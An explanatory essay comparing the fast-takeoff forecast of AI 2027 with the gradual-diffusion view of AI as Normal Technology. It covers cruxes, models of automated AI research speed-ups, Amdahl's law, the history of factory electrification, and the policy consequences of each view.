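# Fast takeoff or gradual diffusion: what forecasters of AI's social impact disagree about, and how cruxes can narrow the gap

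## What the two views disagree about

Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change society a great deal but disagree about how long the change will take. In the fast-takeoff view, AI will take over the work of AI research within years, improve very quickly from then on, and transform society soon afterwards. In the gradual-diffusion view, the effects will spread over decades, because people, firms and institutions change slowly however good the technology becomes. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, published within about two weeks of each other in April 2025, became the reference points for these two views. Writers in magazines such as Prospect soon contrasted the two documents. Both reached far more readers than their writers had expected, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two groups wrote together for Asterisk later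 that year.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others. In the scenario, the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task, by December. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expect the impact of such systems over the following decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

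In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. In the world they describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, people and organisations still control it, and a growing share of human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They do not try to predict what comes after it, because, they write, someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

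The two documents also differ in purpose, which makes them awkward to compare. Kokotajlo and his co-writers aim only to predict accurately, and they don't endorse many of the choices their characters make. Narayanan and Kapoor give advice as well as a forecast, and they think people can and should keep AI under control. Their forecast might fail just because companies and governments ignored the advice.

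### From the laboratory to society

People use the phrase "AI progress" for several different things, and a good deal of the argument goes astray there. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, and both of these from adoption and diffusion. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives language models as an example of a capability, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI as early adoption. An invented case, a system that can draft legal contracts, shows the whole route in five stages:

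1. A capability in the laboratory. A company trains a language model, and in a blind test experienced lawyers rate its supply contracts as highly as those of a junior colleague. Nobody outside the company has used it.
2. A product. A software firm builds a drafting tool around the model. The tool has to read a law firm's old contracts, know which clauses a given client always refuses, mark its changes for a reviewer and keep one client's papers away from another's.
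3. Deployment, which means making the capability available to users. One Monday the tool appears on the screens of all four hundred lawyers at a large firm.
4. Diffusion, the spread of actual, productive use, together with the changes in work and rules that such use needs. Some lawyers try the tool once and go back to their templates. Others learn where it goes wrong. Partners decide who must check a draft, insurers decide whether they will cover a mistake in it, and clients ask why they still pay by the hour.
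5. A social effect. Contracts may become cheap enough for a corner shop to have proper ones. Law firms may hire fewer beginners. Or both parties to every deal may use the tool to produce longer contracts, and nobody gains much.

The last of these outcomes is plausible. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where they develop the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that competition in legal services can cancel out the gains from AI, because each side uses it to outdo the other.

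Diffusion through a firm can take years even when deployment takes a day, so the number of people with access is a poor measure of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion" and give ChatGPT as an example. Almost a year after OpenAI gave its users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of them used those models on any given day. The figure predates GPT-5, released in August 2025, which began choosing the model automatically and sharply raised the use of reasoning models. This quick rise after months of low use supports the distinction between deployment and diffusion, but it also suggests that some of the delay comes from clumsy products, which companies can fix faster than they can change the habits of a profession.

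The five stages also suggest that both forecasts could be right. The dated milestones in *AI 2027* all belong to the first stage, inside one company, which for a time withholds its best systems from the public. The "decades" in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast belong mainly to the fourth and fifth. Laboratories could therefore have astonishing systems by the end of the 2020s while offices look much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast does not depend on capabilities stalling. When GPT-5 disappointed many people and some of them warmed to the essay, the two replied that no single weak release or breakthrough should decide whether people agree with them.

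The views still conflict on two points. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's direct reply to the essay, the *AI 2027* side disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build the most advanced systems without long experience of real use. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison by Second Thoughts, takes its title from this second disagreement, over whether AI can become extremely capable in relative isolation or whether developers must keep learning from real-world use.

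### Strong AGI, takeoff and general-purpose technology

People use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) in so many ways that two forecasters can give different dates for it and agree about everything else. In their joint statement, the two camps chose a demanding definition. Strong AGI, which they also call "humans in the cloud", is AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, and does so faster and more cheaply. A system that drafts excellent contracts falls well short of this. Strong AGI could also do the work of the partner who supervises the drafting, and would learn a new area of law when the firm moved into one.

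Even when the two camps agree on a definition of AGI, they picture it differently. According to the statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor see any form of AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, so they do not think a company could finish building it in a laboratory. They accept that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo and his colleagues see present systems as forerunners of strong AGI and think it is more likely than not within that decade.

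Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or a few years. *AI 2027* predicts continuous progress that becomes very fast, though the word "takeoff" suggests a sudden leap and critics sometimes attack the scenario for predicting one. The AI Futures Project expresses the speed of progress as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the fictional company in the scenario makes as much progress in algorithms in a week as its staff would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. No figure is more than two and a half times the one before. Someone who looked only in January and September 2027 would still see what seemed like a jump, because by September the company would be making about a year's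 progress every week.

A general-purpose technology is one that finds uses in most parts of the economy and sets off further inventions in many of them. Electricity, computers and the internet are the standard examples, and Narayanan and Kapoor place AI among them. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as earlier powerful technologies did, with surprises along the way. Many readers have misunderstood the word, which does not imply that AI is a minor invention. Electricity was a major one, and it took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up clearly in productivity figures. In AI as Normal Technology, they concede that plain "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and they place their own expectations about jobs at the more aggressive end of what economists predict.

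### What a crux is, and what makes a forecast testable

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger matter in dispute. Suppose a couple disagree about buying an old house. He thinks it will ruin them, and she thinks they could live there cheaply for thirty years. If a surveyor found the roof sound, he would drop most of his objections, and if the surveyor found it rotten, she would decide against buying it. The condition of the roof is therefore a crux for both of them. They also disagree about the kitchen, which he finds hideous, but settling that would not change either person's mind about the house. The length of the drive to work might be a crux for her but not for him.

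The AI dispute is lopsided in the same way. Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the *AI 2027* writers, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own ability to improve AI, as a central crux. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it, because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI systems and that better technical design cannot remove them. They say Alexander's cruxes are quite different from their own. But they grant in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That makes it something of a crux for them too, in the ordinary sense of the word.

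A crux only helps if both people can recognise the answer when it arrives. "AI will transform the legal profession" doesn't work as a crux because it has no date, and an optimist and a sceptic could look at the same law firms in 2035 and each claim to have been right. A survey could disprove the forecast that "by the end of 2030, most large American law firms will have AI write the first draft of most of their contracts", once someone has defined "large firm" and "first draft".

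The AI Futures Project says it put so many dates and numbers into a scenario that will certainly be wrong in places so that readers can check years later who was right. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario of the coming years in August 2021. He foresaw models that reason in steps, wide-ranging American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His forecasts of social effects did much worse, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. This is only one forecaster and one scenario, but because his claims were specific, readers can see that he did well on the first of the five stages and badly on the fifth.

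However, outcomes defined precisely enough to settle easily are often narrow. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a machine could pass such exams without being able to replace professional workers, so the forecast is little help in judging what people care about. They also doubt that people will necessarily be able to tell whether someone has built AGI, even after it has happened.

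Their own caution creates the opposite difficulty, because it leaves their critics with fewer dated claims to test. They say 2027 will look pretty much like 2025, and they think detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other side's worldview. That may be an honest report of what they can foresee.

### Why the dispute matters for policy

A government that expects a sudden change has to act before it has seen much harm. In *AI 2027*, officials begin seriously considering an arms-control treaty and an emergency shutdown system for data centres in August 2027, four months before superintelligence arrives in the story. Real treaties usually take far longer than four months. Anyone who gives the scenario substantial weight therefore has a reason to start on such measures early, while the evidence for them is still thin.

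Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Building it takes years of spending by many different bodies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they propose AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on models that anyone can download. They accept that nonproliferation would look appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligence were coming. But if AI is a normal technology, they argue, nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if a single barrier fails.

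Some measures are worth taking on either view, and the joint statement lists several, including independent audits and whistleblower protection. Policies that would help in one future but do damage in the other are harder to judge. The clearest example is the free release of powerful models, which spreads defensive tools and weakens monopolies. Those benefits are valuable if change takes decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that free release could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautious support for such policies, with a readiness to change course.

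Slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers does not have to wait for a profession to reorganise. So Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Derek Thompson, whom they were replying to in May 2026, accepts their economics but not their policy. He agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but still thinks its cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies may release.

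## The case for a fast takeoff

Proponents of a fast takeoff argue that automated AI research could keep speeding up even without more computers, and that the resulting AI could remove many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. They have worked out the claim about research in far more detail than the claim about society.

### The milestones in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came with several research supplements by its writers. *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when AI will outperform a leading company's best programmers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) takes that moment as given and estimates how soon superintelligence would follow. Eli Lifland is a professional forecaster who also helped write the scenario.

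The two separate hardware, meaning the amount of computing power (compute) a company uses, from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AI. They focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. So they hold training compute fixed and list four milestones. The speed-up in the table is the same research multiplier that the scenario uses. The last column gives their median estimate of how long people alone would need to reach the next milestone.

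| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
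| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

A company has a superhuman coder when, with 5% of its compute, it could run 30 times as many AI coders as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding would then go about 100 times faster, but research as a whole only about five times faster, because people would still choose the experiments and the computers would still need time to run them. (The scenario shows a slightly lower figure, 4, for March 2027.) They reach the figure of five by combining separate gains. When coding takes almost no time, a company can give all its computers to its most promising project, which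 it would not do today because the machines would sit idle while the team wrote code. They put this gain at 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments, fewer bugs and more elaborate tests add further gains, and they subtract a little because identical copies share blind spots. The total comes to 5.8, but they settle on 5 and call it a guess.

The superhuman researcher also chooses the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how many times faster this would make progress. Adding up separate gains gave 417, which they thought too high. Two calculations from small surveys gave 26 and 24. To get 26, they imagined every researcher in the company working 30 times as fast. Each would then have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thought, which they estimated would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22% of its present rate. Overall progress would be 30 times 22%,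 or roughly 7 times as fast as now. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then took off about half for the loss of diversity. They extrapolated the 22% from an informal poll that six AI safety researchers answered.

Above the human range, they rely on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best. For taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times as fast as with all-median staff. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. That multiplies the speed of progress by about 10, raising the multiplier from 25 to 250. They estimate more roughly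 that the remaining gap adds another factor of 8.

These speed-ups turn more than a century of human research into about a year. Four years of human work takes about four months as the speed-up climbs from 5 to 25 times, and 95 years takes about two months as it climbs from 250 to 2,000 times. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected the early gaps to take longer. Their median between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher was about a year, compared with about four months for Kokotajlo and Lifland. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the pair say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

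A common objection is that the slowest part of research will limit the speed of the whole. If gathering data from people takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make each experiment more useful. An AI that chose experiments three times as informative would triple the rate of progress even if every experiment took as long as before. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but a speed-up in the thousands would then need research taste far beyond the best human's, and the evidence that such taste is possible is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that research ability among people shows no sign of levelling off at the top, but they call extrapolating from this highly speculative. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* puts the speed-up at the end of the scenario at 2,500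 times, or roughly a decade's progress every day or so, and says the scenario has too little detail about what AI research consists of.

### How the feedback loop works

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, approach the same question through economics. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, gives a toy example. Suppose a data centre has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to make the AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same data centre can run two AI researchers. However, researchers find the easy ideas first. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

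If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and infinitely many would occur within eight months of the start. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Economists use a similar equation for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

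A is the level of software, which can be thought of as the number of equally good AI workers that a fixed set of computers can run. R is the amount of research going on, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's efforts when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

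While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because better software means more AI researchers. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and the next improvement comes sooner. The usual way to express this is the ratio r = λ/β. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

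Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes 6 months. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

| λ (and r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

A modest difference in r is therefore enough to change the wait from three years to ten. In the fastest case, A becomes infinite after about 46 months, which is impossible, so realistic versions of the model include a ceiling.

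Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat research as a mixture of labour and compute for experiments. Since they hold compute fixed, extra AI researchers help less, and r becomes λα/β, where α (alpha) is the weight of labour in the mixture and equals 1 in the simpler formula. Their central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2, as in the top row of the table, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Starting from the same six months, ten doublings would take about 52 months instead of 35.

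### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work, because r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Davidson and Houlden say the best data come from computer vision. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times each time research effort doubled. Forethought reports a range of 0.8 to 2.4 around that figure. Epoch's central estimates for other fields vary from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

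Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies improve AI after its main training as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines on which to look for easy gains | 1.7 |
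| Improvements become harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments up and down nearly cancel. Several of these adjustments are little more than judgement. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, is a compromise between the results of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden consider any value from 0.4 to 3.6 possible, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

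They then simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at a company. They assume that software research immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with 8 as the central value. They also guess that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching a ceiling. They place the ceiling this high partly because the first such AI might need 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in thirty years of learning. In the simulations, AI has a roughly 60% chance of making more than three years of ordinary progress in one year, and a roughly 20% chance of making more than ten. Three years took the field from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT, and the simulated progress would start from AI that could already do the whole job of a human AI researcher.

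Much of this comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software research at eight times its usual pace would produce four years' worth of ordinary progress in a year without accelerating further. A short burst is therefore possible even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before it slowed. However, the simulations leave out some sources of delay, such as pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or take legal advice. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers.

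They roughly estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply a higher r, of about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years' worth of research produces an AI equal to a company's median researcher, and that another five produces one equal to its best researcher, who would make about five times as much progress. A 50% increase in research therefore yields more than two doublings of progress. They think Davidson's method misses much of the gain, because it mostly counts how much less compute new software needs to do what old software did. Old software may never be able to do some of the things that new software does, however much compute it has. Similarly, they argue, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. They may be right, but gains of this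 kind are much harder to measure, so the higher estimate relies more on intuition.

The *AI 2027* team's later work is less bullish on a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", which can take over all of a company's coding work, and tests whether better research taste alone would then make progress accelerate. With Lifland's median assumptions, it would not, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In the original forecast, each took about 30% less time. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. More compute and better coding would add some speed. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland put the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. He therefore still considered a fast takeoff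 more likely than not, but not one as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on its dates. He thought arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any particular parameter.

### From better AI to a changed society

In the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* co-writer Thomas Larsen agree that AI spreads slowly at present, and that industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI and build the interfaces and working methods it needs. They expect this to change when strong AGI arrives, or somewhat before.

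One reason to expect a fast takeoff is that strong AGI would do much of the adapting itself. A law firm that buys a drafting tool today has to fit its work around the tool's weaknesses. It could take on strong AGI much as it takes on an able new remote colleague. The AI would read the old files, use the firm's existing software and learn which clauses a client dislikes. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks, so staff could not rely on finding other work as AI took over their old tasks.

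Kapoor expects people to keep the job of checking AI's work. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a public debate in May 2025 in which Lifland thought this job would last only briefly, until AI became better at it too.

In *AI 2027*, as quoted in Weinberg's *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, superintelligent AI designs robots for physical work at superhuman speed, while buying and assembling the equipment takes longer. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. America makes about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that a company that bought and converted a tenth of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, output is heading for a million a month by the middle of 2028. At one robot per car, that would take the equivalent of the whole American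 car industry, so the forecast needs either many more factories or factories that work much better than today's.

Competition gives firms and governments a reason to adopt AI quickly. A firm that waits for its profession to get comfortable with AI may lose its clients to one that doesn't wait, and a government that holds back may face a rival with far better weapons. According to dkalish, the *AI 2027* side expects both profit and the rivalry between America and China to overcome slow adoption. Weinberg agrees that the military pressure is real, but he also expects a strong public backlash as people lose their jobs and humanoid robots become common, and he does not know which pressure would be stronger.

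Critics can fairly say that adoption is the least argued part of the case. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, in Astral Codex Ten, lists the scenario's supplements, which cover compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but not adoption. Adoption gets less argument partly because nobody can work out in detail what something much cleverer than themselves would plan. Second Thoughts compares the problem to writing a genius into a story, which is hard for an author who isn't one.

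Some economists expect most of AI's value to come from wide use across the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this may well be true in the end, but that automated research would first unlock huge capabilities in a short time. If so, the speed of research matters most, and today's rate of adoption is a poor guide because firms would be adopting a different kind of AI. Lifland adds that AI would speed up chip design, chip production and the economy in general. These take longer to improve than software, but he thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference.

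This reply is convincing about obstacles that come from the AI's own shortcomings, such as unreliable work or the need for special software. It is less convincing about obstacles that come from other people. A brilliant AI lawyer still cannot appear in a court that admits only human lawyers, and legislators and judges decide whether to change that rule. For these obstacles, the case depends on a political forecast that competition will make governments give way, as they do in the scenario when they create the economic zones, and it offers little evidence for that forecast. Opponents would also have some warning. Weinberg points out that a country cannot rebuild its army and economy in secret, because it would have to make so many physical things.

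## The case for gradual diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI method changes society only after people have turned it into products, learned to use those products and rearranged their organisations and laws around them. They build their case on obstacles outside the AI companies, where the case for a fast takeoff is weakest. They wrote their Knight First Amendment Institute essay to state a worldview, not to answer every objection to it. Much of the reasoning came later, especially in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

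### Four stages and what slows them

Inventing new methods has been the fastest stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor think herding slows it. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades most of them neglected neural networks, the approach behind today's leading systems. The field's growth may make this worse. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. The publication rate of AI papers doubles in less than two years. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this only as a possible constraint, and they say their forecast would stand even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

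Companies then have to turn methods into products. General methods have made this much easier in some fields; a translation app, for example, is now almost trivial to build. Learning by trial and error is also very fast when mistakes do no harm. According to Second Thoughts, the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which yields better data. But that loop took over two decades, because a company cannot safely speed up learning by putting many more half-tested cars on the road.

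Part of that delay came from the AI's inefficient learning. A teenager learns to drive in tens of hours, and software that learned as efficiently would have needed far fewer miles. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will make AI learn every task efficiently. They point out that language models can already learn from a few examples, but only for a limited range of tasks.

Once a product exists, people have to learn what it is good for and where it goes wrong. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that can't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease. After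 that experience, hospitals have good reason to try the next tool slowly. Even where errors matter less, use lags far behind access. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

In the last stage, organisations and law adapt. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforms that need many parties to agree may not happen at all. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar lag when they compiled about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these uses still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check.

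These stages feed back into one another, so a delay in a later stage also slows the earlier ones. Much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, and an AI company can learn it only by working with that organisation. Hospitals and banks may refuse to share their data, or the law may forbid it. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

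### Limits outside the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI might plan better drug trials than any human, for example, but it could not run large experiments on people unless society let it. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will not and should not allow this, so they conclude that no AI will be able to do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. They make the same point about economic policy, where learning something new often means trying a policy on a population.

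This argument relies on a distinction between intelligence and power, defined as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically similar to people who lived before agriculture, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. An AI's power would likewise depend on the tools, money and permissions people gave it.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say these limits "are (and should be)" external. The words in brackets matter because a legislature can repeal a licensing rule and a hospital can stop checking an AI's work. The claim that outside limits will hold is therefore partly a forecast about politics, as is the opposing claim that competition will remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor have more historical evidence, but it comes from technologies that put less pressure on the rules than strong AGI would.

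If the main limits lie outside AI systems, news about the systems is weak evidence of how fast society will change. This is why the two did not count the disappointment over GPT-5 as support for their view. They saw the model as a different kind of success because OpenAI had concentrated on making it easy to use, the sort of work they predict companies will have to do.

They treat impressive news the same way. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in the newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither it nor the code. But they counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They could accept this without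 changing their forecast because an operating system that nobody uses is still at the first stage.

### Electric factories and national power

Factory electrification is the historical case they rely on most. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison and Swan introduced the carbon-filament light bulb in 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1900, electric motors still provided no more than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1930 it was 80%, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina.

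Factory owners had sensible reasons to delay switching to electricity. As History News Network explains in its retelling of David's account, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with workshops stacked on several floors around it and drive belts that all ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the belts and the building gained very little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, usually in a new single-storey building. Workers also had more freedom to organise their tasks, so firms had to change how they hired and trained people. Knocking down a sound steam factory to make these changes made no sense, so many owners waited until the old one wore out.

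David wrote the paper for economists who were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that these economists were as far in time from the first memory chips and microprocessors, which appeared in 1969 and 1970, as an observer in 1900 was from the light bulb. American productivity growth picked up later in the 1990s, which made his comparison look prescient.

Electrification is strong evidence that a technology can be available for decades before most of its benefits appear, but weaker evidence about how many decades AI will need. David and Wright compared American factories with British ones in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* and rejected a purely technological explanation of the American productivity surge of the 1920s. The gains from electricity varied a great deal between countries and industries. Electricity also needed power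 stations, wires and often new buildings, whereas a company can release an AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release probably speeds diffusion, but only slightly, because it shortens just one of many steps.

They also credit the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country becomes the leading power by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy, and not, as a common theory holds, by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and mass-production methods through American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan excelled in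 electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

Ding's cases are few, and they concern which country gains most from a technology rather than how many years the technology takes to spread. But they do show that a country may gain surprisingly little from inventing something first. Even supporters of American controls on chip exports to China expect them to widen America's lead by no more than a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a gain matters little if AI takes decades to spread.

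### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Very capable AI can speed up a job surprisingly little if it leaves part of the job untouched. Suppose a lawyer spends 100 hours on a case, and AI does 60 hours' worth of that work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 but the other 40 remain, so the case takes 46 hours and the whole job is about 2.2 times faster. Even an AI that did its part instantly would leave 40 hours of work, so the speedup could never exceed 2.5 times.

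Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, making the AI another ten times faster barely helps, while raising the share of the job it does from 60% to 90% helps far more. Much of the dispute is about which row firms will be in. Strong AGI could by definition do virtually everything, which would put firms near the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to stay near the top for a long time, because clients, courts and managers will want people to specify the work and check it.

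They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. Earlier software already sped up much of the easy office work, and what remains slow is often held up by regulation or other outside constraints. The formula can even overstate AI's effect here, since it counts hours of work and ignores waiting. If the court cannot hear the case for six months, the client waits six months even if the lawyer drafts everything in an afternoon.

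Falling prices also support the case for gradual diffusion. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and makes up a smaller share of the economy's output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to whatever AI cannot yet do, including work that does not exist yet. They conclude that there would still be jobs even if AI could one day do every task people do today. Mechanisation has worked this way so far, but they grant that strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

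### An economist's estimate

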